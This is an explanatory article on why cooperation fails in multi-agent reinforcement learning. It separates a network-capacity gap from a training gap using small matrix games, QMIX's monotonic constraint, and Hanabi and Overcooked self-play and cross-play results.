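# Network size or training dynamics: why cooperation fails in multi-agent reinforcement learning

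## What does it mean for a cooperating network to be too small, or badly trained?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, all the agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the team's reward.

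Larger networks often do better at cooperation, but it is hard to tell why. Size here mostly means width, the number of units in each layer. Suppose a team of narrow networks keeps failing to coordinate. A researcher doubles the width, changes nothing else, and the team succeeds. (An experiment that changes or removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed is called an ablation.) Two explanations fit this result. The narrow networks may have lacked representational capacity, meaning that no setting of their weights would have produced a good cooperative policy. Or they may have been able to represent such a policy, but training never reached it, and the wide networks were easier to train.

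*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares two network sizes in an appendix. In populations of agents that could punish one another, networks with 128 units gave more consistent results than networks with 64, whose 95% confidence interval at convergence was much wider. This doesn't necessarily mean that 64 units are too few. If the wide interval comes from differences between training runs, then some 64-unit runs ended up cooperating more than others, and the best of those runs is evidence of what a 64-unit network can represent.

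Work on single agents has the same ambiguity. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), returns on a simulated walker that observes only velocities rose with network width, but with diminishing gains. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), wider four-layer networks consistently beat narrower ones, but an eight-layer network of modest width beat the widest of them in all three environments, so adding units per layer is only one way to make a network larger. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) studied very simple one-shot games because nobody knew what the networks in larger cooperative tasks were learning, or how to improve them where they failed.

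### Shared reward and private views

The standard formal model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities of state changes and observations, and one reward function for the whole team. At every step, each agent picks an action using only its own history of observations and actions. The environment then moves to a new state, the team gets a reward, and each agent gets its own partial observation.

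Write $\pi$ for the joint policy, the collection of everyone's individual policies. Its return is the total reward it can expect to collect,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the agents' joint action, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best possible return, $J^*$, is the maximum over joint policies in which every agent acts on its own information. An all-seeing controller might score higher, but that difference belongs to the task, and no choice of network removes it.

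With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, Amato's formula gives a single agent $2^{2^{10}}$ such deterministic policies, a 309-digit number, and a pair of agents the square of that. A network that receives only the latest observation can express only reactive policies, which, Amato notes, can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. To use the history, the network needs memory, typically a recurrent layer that carries a summary of it from step to step, and extra width can't replace that memory.

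Many training methods use two kinds of network: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic is not needed after training, so it can use information that no single agent has during play, such as every agent's observations at once. Other methods have no separate actor. A network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so this network determines the policy.

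### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the evidence on coordination comes from two games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for learning agents. Two to five players try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrongly played card. A perfect game scores 25, and under the published rules losing all three lives scores 0.

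Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, which is not enough for 25 cards that each have a colour and a rank. Good players therefore use their actions to convey extra information. If a player points out a partner's single red card, the partner can infer that it is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Teams can also settle on a convention, an arbitrary but mutually consistent way of coordinating. Some trained agents learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which works only with partners that follow the same convention.

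Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the second test from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it, for a shared reward of 20. Each cook has six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. The original five kitchens pose different problems:

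- Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook easier access to some of the work, and the test is whether they divide it accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes them travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a good plan that is easy to miss, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

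Unlike Hanabi players, the cooks have no private information. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that the original game is fully observable, so agents may never need to communicate. The game is hard because they must coordinate their timing and movement and work out who does what.

### Two ways to lose return

Let $w$ stand for the size of the network, and let $J^*_w$ be the best return that any setting of the weights achieves when every agent's network has that size. Then the shortfall of a trained team splits exactly in two:

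$$J^* - J(\text{trained}) = \big[J^* - J^*_w\big] + \big[J^*_w - J(\text{trained})\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the capacity gap, the return lost because no setting of this network's weights gives the best possible policy. The right-hand bracket is the training gap, the return lost because training ended with weights worse than the best ones possible for this network. Neither gap can be negative. Since training involves chance, $J(\text{trained})$ varies from run to run, so it makes sense to compare averages over several random seeds, the numbers that fix each run's random choices.

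In a made-up example, the best possible return is 24, and trained teams score 15 at width 64 and 21 at width 256. Two different situations could produce these scores.

| Invented figures | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Return after training, in both cases | 15 | 21 |
| Case A: best return the width allows | 16 | 23 |
| Case A: capacity gap, training gap | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Case B: best return the width allows | 23 | 24 |
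| Case B: capacity gap, training gap | 1, 8 | 0, 3 |

In case A, no improvement in training could lift the narrow team above 16, whereas in case B a better procedure could take the same team to 23 without adding a unit. The wide team gains 6 points in both cases, and a researcher sees only the top row.

$J^*_w$ can't be read from a training log, but researchers can bound it from below. If anyone finds weights of size $w$ that score 22, then $J^*_w$ is at least 22. The weights can come from reinforcement learning or from another method, such as distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another that is already trained. Failure is much weaker evidence that $J^*_w$ is low, because good weights may exist even if a hundred runs fail to find them. $J^*$ isn't always known either. Hanabi's maximum score is 25, but some deals are unwinnable, so the best average return is somewhat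 below 25.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that a wider feedforward network can reproduce a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero. Widening such a network therefore cannot lower $J^*_w$ or increase the capacity gap. The training gap can grow, as it did in case A. The critic doesn't choose actions, so its size doesn't affect the capacity gap, and if widening only the critic improves a team, the improvement came through training.

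Jiao and colleagues review a similar split in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best network in the class against the best possible predictor, and corresponds to the capacity gap. Optimisation error measures how far the training algorithm stops short of the best available fit to the data, and statistical error comes from having a finite sample. Both fall under the training gap here. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cites a 2008 paper by Bottou and Bousquet for a clear version of a closely related split. The analogy is limited because cooperating agents generate their own data, which also depends on a partner who may also be changing.

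### Inside the training gap

Training dynamics means everything that determines which policy a run reaches, out of those the network can express: the optimiser, exploration, the data and the partner's own learning. A training gap can come from any of these.

Some of the training difficulty would remain even if the partner never changed. If one player's policy is frozen, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the partner's moves become part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with a fixed model of human play. Even in this setting, the optimiser may stall at a mediocre policy, or the run may end too early.

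Learning to cooperate is harder when the partner is also learning. The partner's updates change the agent's learning problem over time, which is called non-stationarity, so a response that was right against last week's partner may be wrong against today's. The agent then has to unlearn as well as learn, which requires plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its data or targets change. Mutual adaptation can also lead to a poor equilibrium. Bard and colleagues describe one in Hanabi in which players send no deliberate information and ignore whatever they receive, so no player has a reason to start signalling or listening alone. Agents can remain in such an equilibrium indefinitely, even if their networks are large enough to represent a good convention. Bard and colleagues consider these inferior equilibria particularly difficult to escape for algorithms that train independent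 agents by turns.

Agents need exploration to leave an established convention, but the usual kind is badly suited to this. A common method is to give a policy a bonus for keeping its action choices random, with a weight called the entropy coefficient. This mostly produces isolated unusual actions. But the value of a new hint depends on how the partner reads it, which depends on when else the player gives that hint. A hint that belongs to an excellent new convention can therefore look like a mistake when tried once under the old one. Bard and colleagues argue that, for this reason, exploring one action at a time can give a misleading estimate of a whole communication scheme's value.

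Researchers can in principle measure poor exploration separately. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) does so for agents built on language models, by calculating the return a perfect exploiter could get from what an agent has discovered so far. The exploration gap is the difference between that return and the optimum, and the exploitation gap is the rest of the loss. In one illustration, a total loss of 12 divides into 3 for exploration and 9 for exploitation. Applying this method to a cooperating pair would not be straightforward, because the best use of a discovery depends on what the partner does with it.

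Training can also have poor coverage, because agents practice only in the situations they meet. Two cooks who always leave plates on the same counter learn little about plates left elsewhere. This hardly affects their performance while they keep to their routine, so it may barely lower $J(\text{trained})$, but they do much worse once something disrupts the routine, as a new partner will.

These contributions don't add up as neatly as the two gaps do, because they interact. An agent that explores poorly encounters fewer situations, and a partner stuck on a bad convention makes the agent's exploration look worse than it is.

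### Good teams that fail together

The returns so far belong to agents that trained together, an arrangement known as self-play, and their return is the self-play score. The cross-play score is the return of agents from separate training runs when someone pairs them up. For two-player games Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ as

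$$XP(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\big),$$

where the superscript is the seat at the table, so each run supplies the first player once and the second player once. Put all the runs in a grid and average: the diagonal gives the average self-play score and the remaining cells the average cross-play score. The difference between the averages is the self-play to cross-play gap.

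How well players score with partners from other training runs is separate from both the capacity gap and the training gap. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small game. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions. If both choose action 1, or both choose action 2, the team gets 2. If one chooses 1 and the other 2, it gets −2. If either chooses action 3, it gets 1. Suppose one training run settles on action 1 and another on action 2. Both teams score 2, the best possible return, so both runs have a capacity gap and a training gap of zero. But a player from one run paired with a player from the other scores −2. A team that always chooses action 3 has a training gap of 1, but its players score 1 with any partner.

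*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play teams settled on one of the nine and scored 1.0 in training, but failed with players from other runs. Strangers picking among nine identical levers would match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The paper's alternative, Other-Play, trains each agent with partners for whom the game's interchangeable parts have been randomly relabelled. Its agents chose the 0.9 lever and still scored 0.9 with strangers.

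Gessler and colleagues list two causes of cross-play failure besides incompatible conventions: runs that were poor to begin with, and policies that are optimal in familiar situations but brittle in unfamiliar ones. Their Button Game isolates the second cause. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. They don't need to agree on which buttons to use, because the rule for reading the bulbs never changes. Even so, agents from ten pairs trained in self-play did well with their own partners and badly with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had practised with only a few bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The self-play pairs therefore failed because their training covered too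 few bulbs, though their low cross-play scores could easily be mistaken for a sign of incompatible conventions.

Wolski and colleagues set a minimum self-play score to avoid mistaking incompetence for miscoordination. Half of the 22 implementations they trained on Yokai, a benchmark proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, fell below it. The minimum also matters when studying network size, because a wider network can raise cross-play scores merely by making weak teams competent. Larger networks can also lower cross-play scores. Among the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest networks scored highest in cross-play.

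## Can either cause make cooperation fail on its own?

Either cause can make cooperation fail on its own. Small games show this because a researcher can remove one cause and see whether the team still fails. If each player keeps an exact table with one value per action, the players can represent every policy, so any failure comes from training. To isolate representation, the researcher lets the team try every combination of actions and fit the results as well as its architecture allows. If the team still chooses badly, poor exploration can't be the reason.

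### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions they chose.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
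| Row plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The players repeat the game and learn by Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ for each of its own actions, and after a round it moves the estimate for the action it took a little way towards the reward $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where $\lambda$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Early on, the players choose almost at random, and over time they increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. Three numbers can stand in any order, so a table can hold the policy "always play 1" as easily as any other. The capacity gap is zero.

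The learners still miss the payoff of 11. While the column player chooses at random, the row player's estimates approach the row averages, which *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives as −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. The column averages also favour action 3. Both players judge correctly that action 1 is a bad choice against a random partner. If the column player plays action 1 with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the row player's action 1 is worth $26p - 15$ and its action 3 is worth $2.5 - 2.5p$, so action 1 is better only if $p$ is above about 0.61. Each player has reason to play action 1 only if the other already plays it most of the time.

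In Claus and Boutilier's runs, both players moved to action 3, for a payoff of 5, but they didn't stay there. When the column player chooses action 3, the row player can raise the payoff to 6 by switching to action 2. The column player then does better by switching to action 2 as well, which raises the payoff to 7. They stay at 7 because if either player tries action 1 alone, the payoff drops to −30. The training gap is 11 − 7 = 4.

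Researchers usually call this failure relative overgeneralisation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as agents converging to a poor equilibrium because they adapt too cautiously to a partner's noisy or misaligned behaviour. The learner judges an action by its average payoff over everything the partner happens to do, instead of its payoff with the partner's best reply. Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium "shadowed" when a player who deviates from it unilaterally can receive less than they ever would by deviating unilaterally from some other pair of actions. The equilibrium with payoff 11 is shadowed because a player who deviates from it can receive −30, while a player who deviates from the pair of third actions never receives less than 0.

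The ordinary learners' three-entry tables can't record all nine joint payoffs, but Claus and Boutilier found that "joint action learners", which observe the partner's actions and keep a value for every joint action, performed much the same. These learners still weighted each value by how often the partner had chosen that action, so a high payoff that depended on a rare action counted for little. In another of the paper's games, they can settle on an outcome worth 2 even though their tables include one worth 10.

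A different update rule solves the climbing game. In 500 trials by Matignon and colleagues, ordinary Q-learners ended on the best joint action 16% of the time, even with the best exploration settings the researchers could find. A method called distributed Q-learning reached it in every trial. It raises an estimate after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one, so the row player's estimates approach the best payoffs in each row, which are 11, 7 and 5. Each player still keeps one value per action.

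This optimism leads the learner to overvalue actions that sometimes get a high reward by luck. When the researchers replaced the guaranteed reward of 7 with two equally likely rewards that average 7, the success rate fell from 100% to 7%. Hysteretic learners, which lower their estimates after bad results but more slowly than they raise them after good ones, still succeeded in 82% of trials. Researchers have since tested optimistic updates in Overcooked.

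### Other failures that tables share

Matignon and colleagues identify five obstacles for independent learners, including shadowed equilibria and non-stationarity. Non-stationarity affects tabular learners as much as neural networks, and it means the convergence guarantees for single-agent Q-learning no longer hold. Claus and Boutilier argue that in fully cooperative repeated games, learners who gradually reduce their exploration will still settle on some equilibrium, but it may be a bad one, and reaching it may take impractically long.

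The remaining three obstacles are easier to see in the penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier. Both players get 10 if both play 1 or both play 3, and 2 if both play 2. If one plays 1 and the other plays 3, they get a penalty, here −100. Every other combination pays 0. Since there are two ways to earn 10, the players have to settle on the same one, which Matignon and colleagues call the Pareto-selection problem. Each player may learn that actions 1 and 3 can both earn 10, but the pair can still get −100 if one player chooses 1 and the other chooses 3.

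Partners' exploration adds noise. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is exploring is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 19% for two agents and 41% for five. An agent that treats every exploratory move as a change of policy can unlearn a good policy, and that change then disturbs its partners.

Random rewards make cooperation harder, because a learner can't tell whether its rewards vary because the game is noisy or because its partner is inconsistent. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to teams of up to five. With fixed rewards, ordinary Q-learners ended on a best joint action in every trial at every team size. With noisy rewards, they succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents and 6% with four.

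The results also depend heavily on how quickly exploration fades. In the two-player penalty game, Matignon and colleagues controlled exploration with a temperature. A player chooses nearly at random when the temperature is high, and almost always picks the action it estimates to be best when the temperature is low. They started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds.

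| Factor per round | Trials ending on a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 in about 80 rounds, before the players have recovered from their early penalties. With 0.998, it is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the players are choosing fairly randomly. Only the schedule differs between these rows, and success ranges from never to nearly always. A researcher who had changed the network size and the schedule together could easily have attributed the difference in success to network size.

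Learning speed can change just as much with the tables held fixed. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019) had two table-based learners jointly control a vehicle on a track. Each agent chooses left or right, the vehicle moves only if they agree, and every step carries a penalty of 1 until they reach the end. The researchers then added a fixed rule that reinterpreted the second agent's two actions as "agree with the first agent" and "disagree". The agents learned much faster with the rule, even though they could already represent the optimal policy, in which both always choose right, without it. Roy and colleagues attribute the gain to less noise in the second agent's updates, because when it chooses to disagree, the vehicle stays where it is whatever the first agent does.

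In games this small, a network large enough to fit every value separately would amount to a table, so there is no reason to expect extra units to remove these failures. They might help a network train in other ways, but they can't let it represent a policy that the tables couldn't.

### What QMIX cannot represent

The best-known representational limit in cooperative learning comes from QMIX, a method that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, designed for agents that train together and then act separately. Each agent has a network that assigns a value $Q_i$ to each of its own actions. A "mixing network" combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate, $Q_{tot}$, of the team's return. The design imposes a monotonic constraint:

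$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX keeps the mixing network's weights non-negative so that raising an agent's own value never lowers the team's estimated value, $Q_{tot}$. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team has therefore picked the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Without this constraint, finding that joint action would require searching the combinations. Seven agents with six actions each have 42 individual values to compare, but 279,936 joint actions.

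An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), is stricter and requires $Q_{tot}$ to be the sum of the agents' values. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues built a two-step game to show the drawback of this restriction. Player 1 first chooses between two rooms. In room A, the team gets 7 whatever it does. In room B, each player chooses between two actions, and the team gets 8 if both choose the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The agents acted at random throughout training, so they saw every outcome, and poor exploration couldn't explain any failure.

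The sum that best fits room B's payoffs, by squared error, gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. Because 6.51 is less than the 7 that room A pays, the team chose room A. QMIX, with a mixing network of only 8 units, learned the value 8.00, so its team chose room B and earned 8. Widening VDN's agent networks would not have helped, because even the best-fitting sum gives room B a top value of only 6.5.

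QMIX meets its own limit in a matrix from Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 beats action 2 by 20 points if the partner plays 1, but is 12 points worse if the partner plays 2. QMIX can't represent this reversal because the agent's action with the higher $Q_i$ must have at least as high a $Q_{tot}$ whatever the partner plays. To rank the 8 highest, QMIX has to overestimate some of the −12s or underestimate some of the 0s. Son and colleagues found that neither VDN nor QMIX learned the best joint action in a game of this type.

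A wider mixing network doesn't remove the limit. Rashid and colleagues note that the mixing network can already approximate any monotonic function arbitrarily closely, so extra units only bring it nearer to the best monotonic fit. The payoffs here aren't monotonic, and no number of non-negative weights will make them so. (How width affects QMIX's results in StarCraft is a separate, experimental question.)

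### Was the best action really out of reach?

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue that QMIX can fail to choose the best joint action even with perfect knowledge of the payoffs, unlimited computing power and complete exploration. Their idealised QMIX finds the monotonic function with the smallest total squared error over all joint actions. For Son and colleagues' matrix, they give a fit with −12 throughout the first row and column and 0 elsewhere. A team using this fit would choose a cell worth 0.

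But a better fit exists. This one is wrong only in the corner, by 20, so its squared error is 400. A fit with 8 in the corner and −6 in the other eight cells also obeys the constraint, ranks the best joint action highest, and has an error of $8 \times 6^2 = 288$. Changing the 8 in the matrix to a 6 shows that the paper's general claim is still right. The lowest error among fits that rank the best action highest is still 288, but a fit with −8.4 across the first row and column and 0 elsewhere has an error of 259.2. An ideal QMIX would learn that fit, which no longer ranks the best action highest, and the team would get 0 instead of 6.

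So on the original matrix, the constraint alone doesn't explain why a trained QMIX misses the payoff of 8. The likely reason is the same as in the climbing game. Against a random partner, action 1 averages −5.33 and the others average −4, so training probably lowers the value of action 1 first. Once both agents rank it last, a method that improves the fit in small steps may never reach the better fit. If so, the standard example of a representational limit in this literature is partly a case of relative overgeneralisation.

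The capacity gap here is zero, because the agents' networks can express the winning policy. If each agent gives its three actions the values 4, 0 and 0, both choose action 1 and the team gets 8. But QMIX can't represent the full set of payoffs, and trying to fit them can lead training to the wrong policy. By the definitions used here, even the altered matrix produces a training gap, although the architecture causes it. The same is true of VDN's failure in the two-step game.

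The remedy in *Weighted QMIX* fits this reading because it keeps the monotonic constraint and changes how much each error counts. In the practical version, joint actions whose value the fit underestimates get a weight of 1, and all others get a smaller weight $\alpha$. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough $\alpha$ always recovers the best joint action in the idealised setting. The method also trains a separate estimate of the joint value, without the constraint, to identify which values are too low. It did better than QMIX in a predator-prey task that QMIX's compromises prevent it from solving. The choice of weights is still partly guesswork. *ReMIX* (2023) calls these schemes heuristic and instead derives weights from an approximate optimisation.

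Son and colleagues dropped the constraint instead. Their method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value. It trains the individual values so that their sum, after a correction for what the agents can't see, equals the joint value at the best joint action and is at least as high everywhere else. The values 4, 0 and 0 meet these conditions for the matrix above without any correction. Greater expressiveness has not made QTRAN the best method in general. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it can outperform VDN and QMIX in some tasks, but more recent methods often outperform it.

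### When no setting of the weights will do

In a true capacity gap, the network cannot express the winning policy. A simple example is two robots that meet in a corridor and score 1 if they step to different sides and 0 otherwise. They run copies of the same network and receive identical observations. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, they always collide. The best they can do is choose at random, which scores 0.5 on average, however wide the network is. One extra input telling each robot whether it is number 1 or number 2 raises the best score to 1. The QMIX agents in the two-step game also shared a network, and Rashid and colleagues gave each agent its identity as an input.

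Width can also be the whole problem. Imagine two agents that both see the same two coins. The team scores 1 if both press a button when the coins differ and neither presses when they match. Each agent's network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. With a single unit, the decision to press depends on whether one weighted sum of the coins passes a threshold, and no such threshold separates "exactly one head" from "no heads or two". The best that such a network can do is to get three of the four cases right, so the team's best average is 0.75. With two units, the network can compute

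$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, so the best average rises to 1. A perfect optimiser could not have got there with one unit.

Either cause can make cooperation fail on its own, and a representational limit may have nothing to do with network size. We can be sure of this only because these games are small enough to check every policy by hand, which nobody can do for Hanabi or Overcooked. A team that scores badly on one of those benchmarks might be limited by what its policies can represent, like the one-unit networks, or by how it was trained, like the tables in the climbing game. Finding out which takes experiments on the benchmark itself.

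## What limits coordination in Hanabi?

In the clearest Hanabi experiment, researchers kept the network fixed and changed one training setting, the entropy coefficient. At the usual value, agents scored almost full marks with the partners they had trained with but much less with agents from other training runs. With a higher coefficient, they did about equally well with both. The first learning agents to play Hanabi had struggled even with their own partners.

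### The first learning agents

Bard and colleagues tested three learning agents in 2019. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) had one feedforward layer and two recurrent (LSTM) layers, each with 256 units. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action, had two feedforward layers of 512 units and no memory beyond the last action. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), which they tested only with two players, explicitly calculated what everyone could infer about the hidden cards from the actions so far. The table gives the average self-play score of the best run.

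| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |

A hand-written program averaged 24.89 with five players, so ACHA's score of 16.80 was at least 8 points below the best possible. We can't tell from the table how much of this gap was due to limited network capacity. Comparing ACHA with Rainbow doesn't help, because ACHA had narrower layers but also a memory and 200 times as much experience (20 billion steps against 100 million). Bard and colleagues mention both the experience and the memory as possible reasons for ACHA's higher scores.

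Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player ACHA teams with the same network and settings, changing only the random seed. About a third were stuck below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving, while the ten best each scored at least 20. The network can therefore score at least 20, so at least 5 points of the stuck runs' shortfall came from training rather than network size.

Bard and colleagues then paired the ten best agents with one another. Scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored close to zero with every partner except their own. The agents had learned different conventions. One agent used colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used them to show which card to play. A player who misreads such hints can soon lose all three of the team's lives, which wipes out every point the team has earned.

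### One network, two entropy coefficients

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. "Independent" means that each player learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment, although here all the players shared one set of weights. The main network had a feedforward layer followed by two LSTM layers, all with 512 units. Each run lasted 10 billion steps. After training, they made the policies greedy, so each player always took its most probable action.

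| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient raised the cross-play score by 9 points and lowered the self-play score by 0.03. The effect was larger with more players, probably in part because each player in these cross-play games comes from a different run. With five players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.77 points, and the cross-play score was still about 2 points below it.

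The 9-point gain is less certain than it looks. An appendix to the paper gives a two-player cross-play score of 22.78 for what appear to be the same low-entropy settings, which would reduce the gain to less than 2 points. The high-entropy score hardly differs between the two sets of runs (24.45 and 24.48). A two-player run took over 40 hours on one graphics processor and a five-player run over 100, so each average comes from only four or five runs. The published standard errors understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if every pairing were independent. The four-player figures, for example, come from 24 seatings of the same four runs. Forkel and colleagues explain how to calculate the error properly, but used the simpler method in their main results to match earlier work and save computing time. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size because it is the same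 for every number of players.

Plain PPO was unlikely to do this well, because researchers had designed several other methods specifically for cross-play. Other-Play works only if someone knows in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable. Off-belief learning trains an agent as if a fixed, different policy had chosen everyone's past actions, which makes it harder for the agent to give past hints a meaning private to its training run. Equivariant networks build the game's symmetries into the architecture, so that swapping two colours in the input swaps them in the output. K-level training teaches each agent to play well with a simpler predecessor. A variant of off-belief learning had set the previous best two-player cross-play score, 24.30. Forkel and colleagues' own version also reached 24.30, but took over 240 hours per run.

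### Why more randomness makes runs agree

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so swapping red and yellow everywhere leaves the game unchanged. A policy is symmetry-equivariant if relabelling the game relabels its actions in the same way and changes nothing else. A policy that uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" and "yellow" to mean something else breaks this symmetry, and another run may well swap the two meanings.

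Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite entropy threshold. If the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ is above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy is symmetry-equivariant. The proof starts from a very large $\alpha$, where the rewards hardly matter and training can settle only on completely random play. As $\alpha$ decreases, this resting point moves smoothly and, for a while, remains the only one. Relabelling the game turns any resting point into a resting point, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

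At a resting point, the probabilities of any two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same situation satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{Q(a)-Q(b)}{\alpha},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the return the player can expect after action $a$, given how everyone plays. Forkel and colleagues' three-action game shows what this does. Matching on action 1 or action 2 pays 2, mixing the two pays −2, and action 3 always pays 1. Suppose both players choose actions 1 and 2 with the same probability $p$. If one player starts to choose action 1 slightly more often than action 2, by a difference $d$ in probability, then the partner's action 1 becomes worth $4d$ more than its action 2. By the formula, the partner will develop a preference of about $(4p/\alpha)\,d$ in response.

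The players' preferences therefore grow if $4p$ is greater than $\alpha$ and die out if it is smaller. The two are equal when $\alpha$ is about 1.10, which agrees with the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2 in Forkel and colleagues' experiments. A small chance preference early in training grows into a convention when $\alpha$ is below the threshold, but at higher values the entropy bonus removes it before the partner can build on it.

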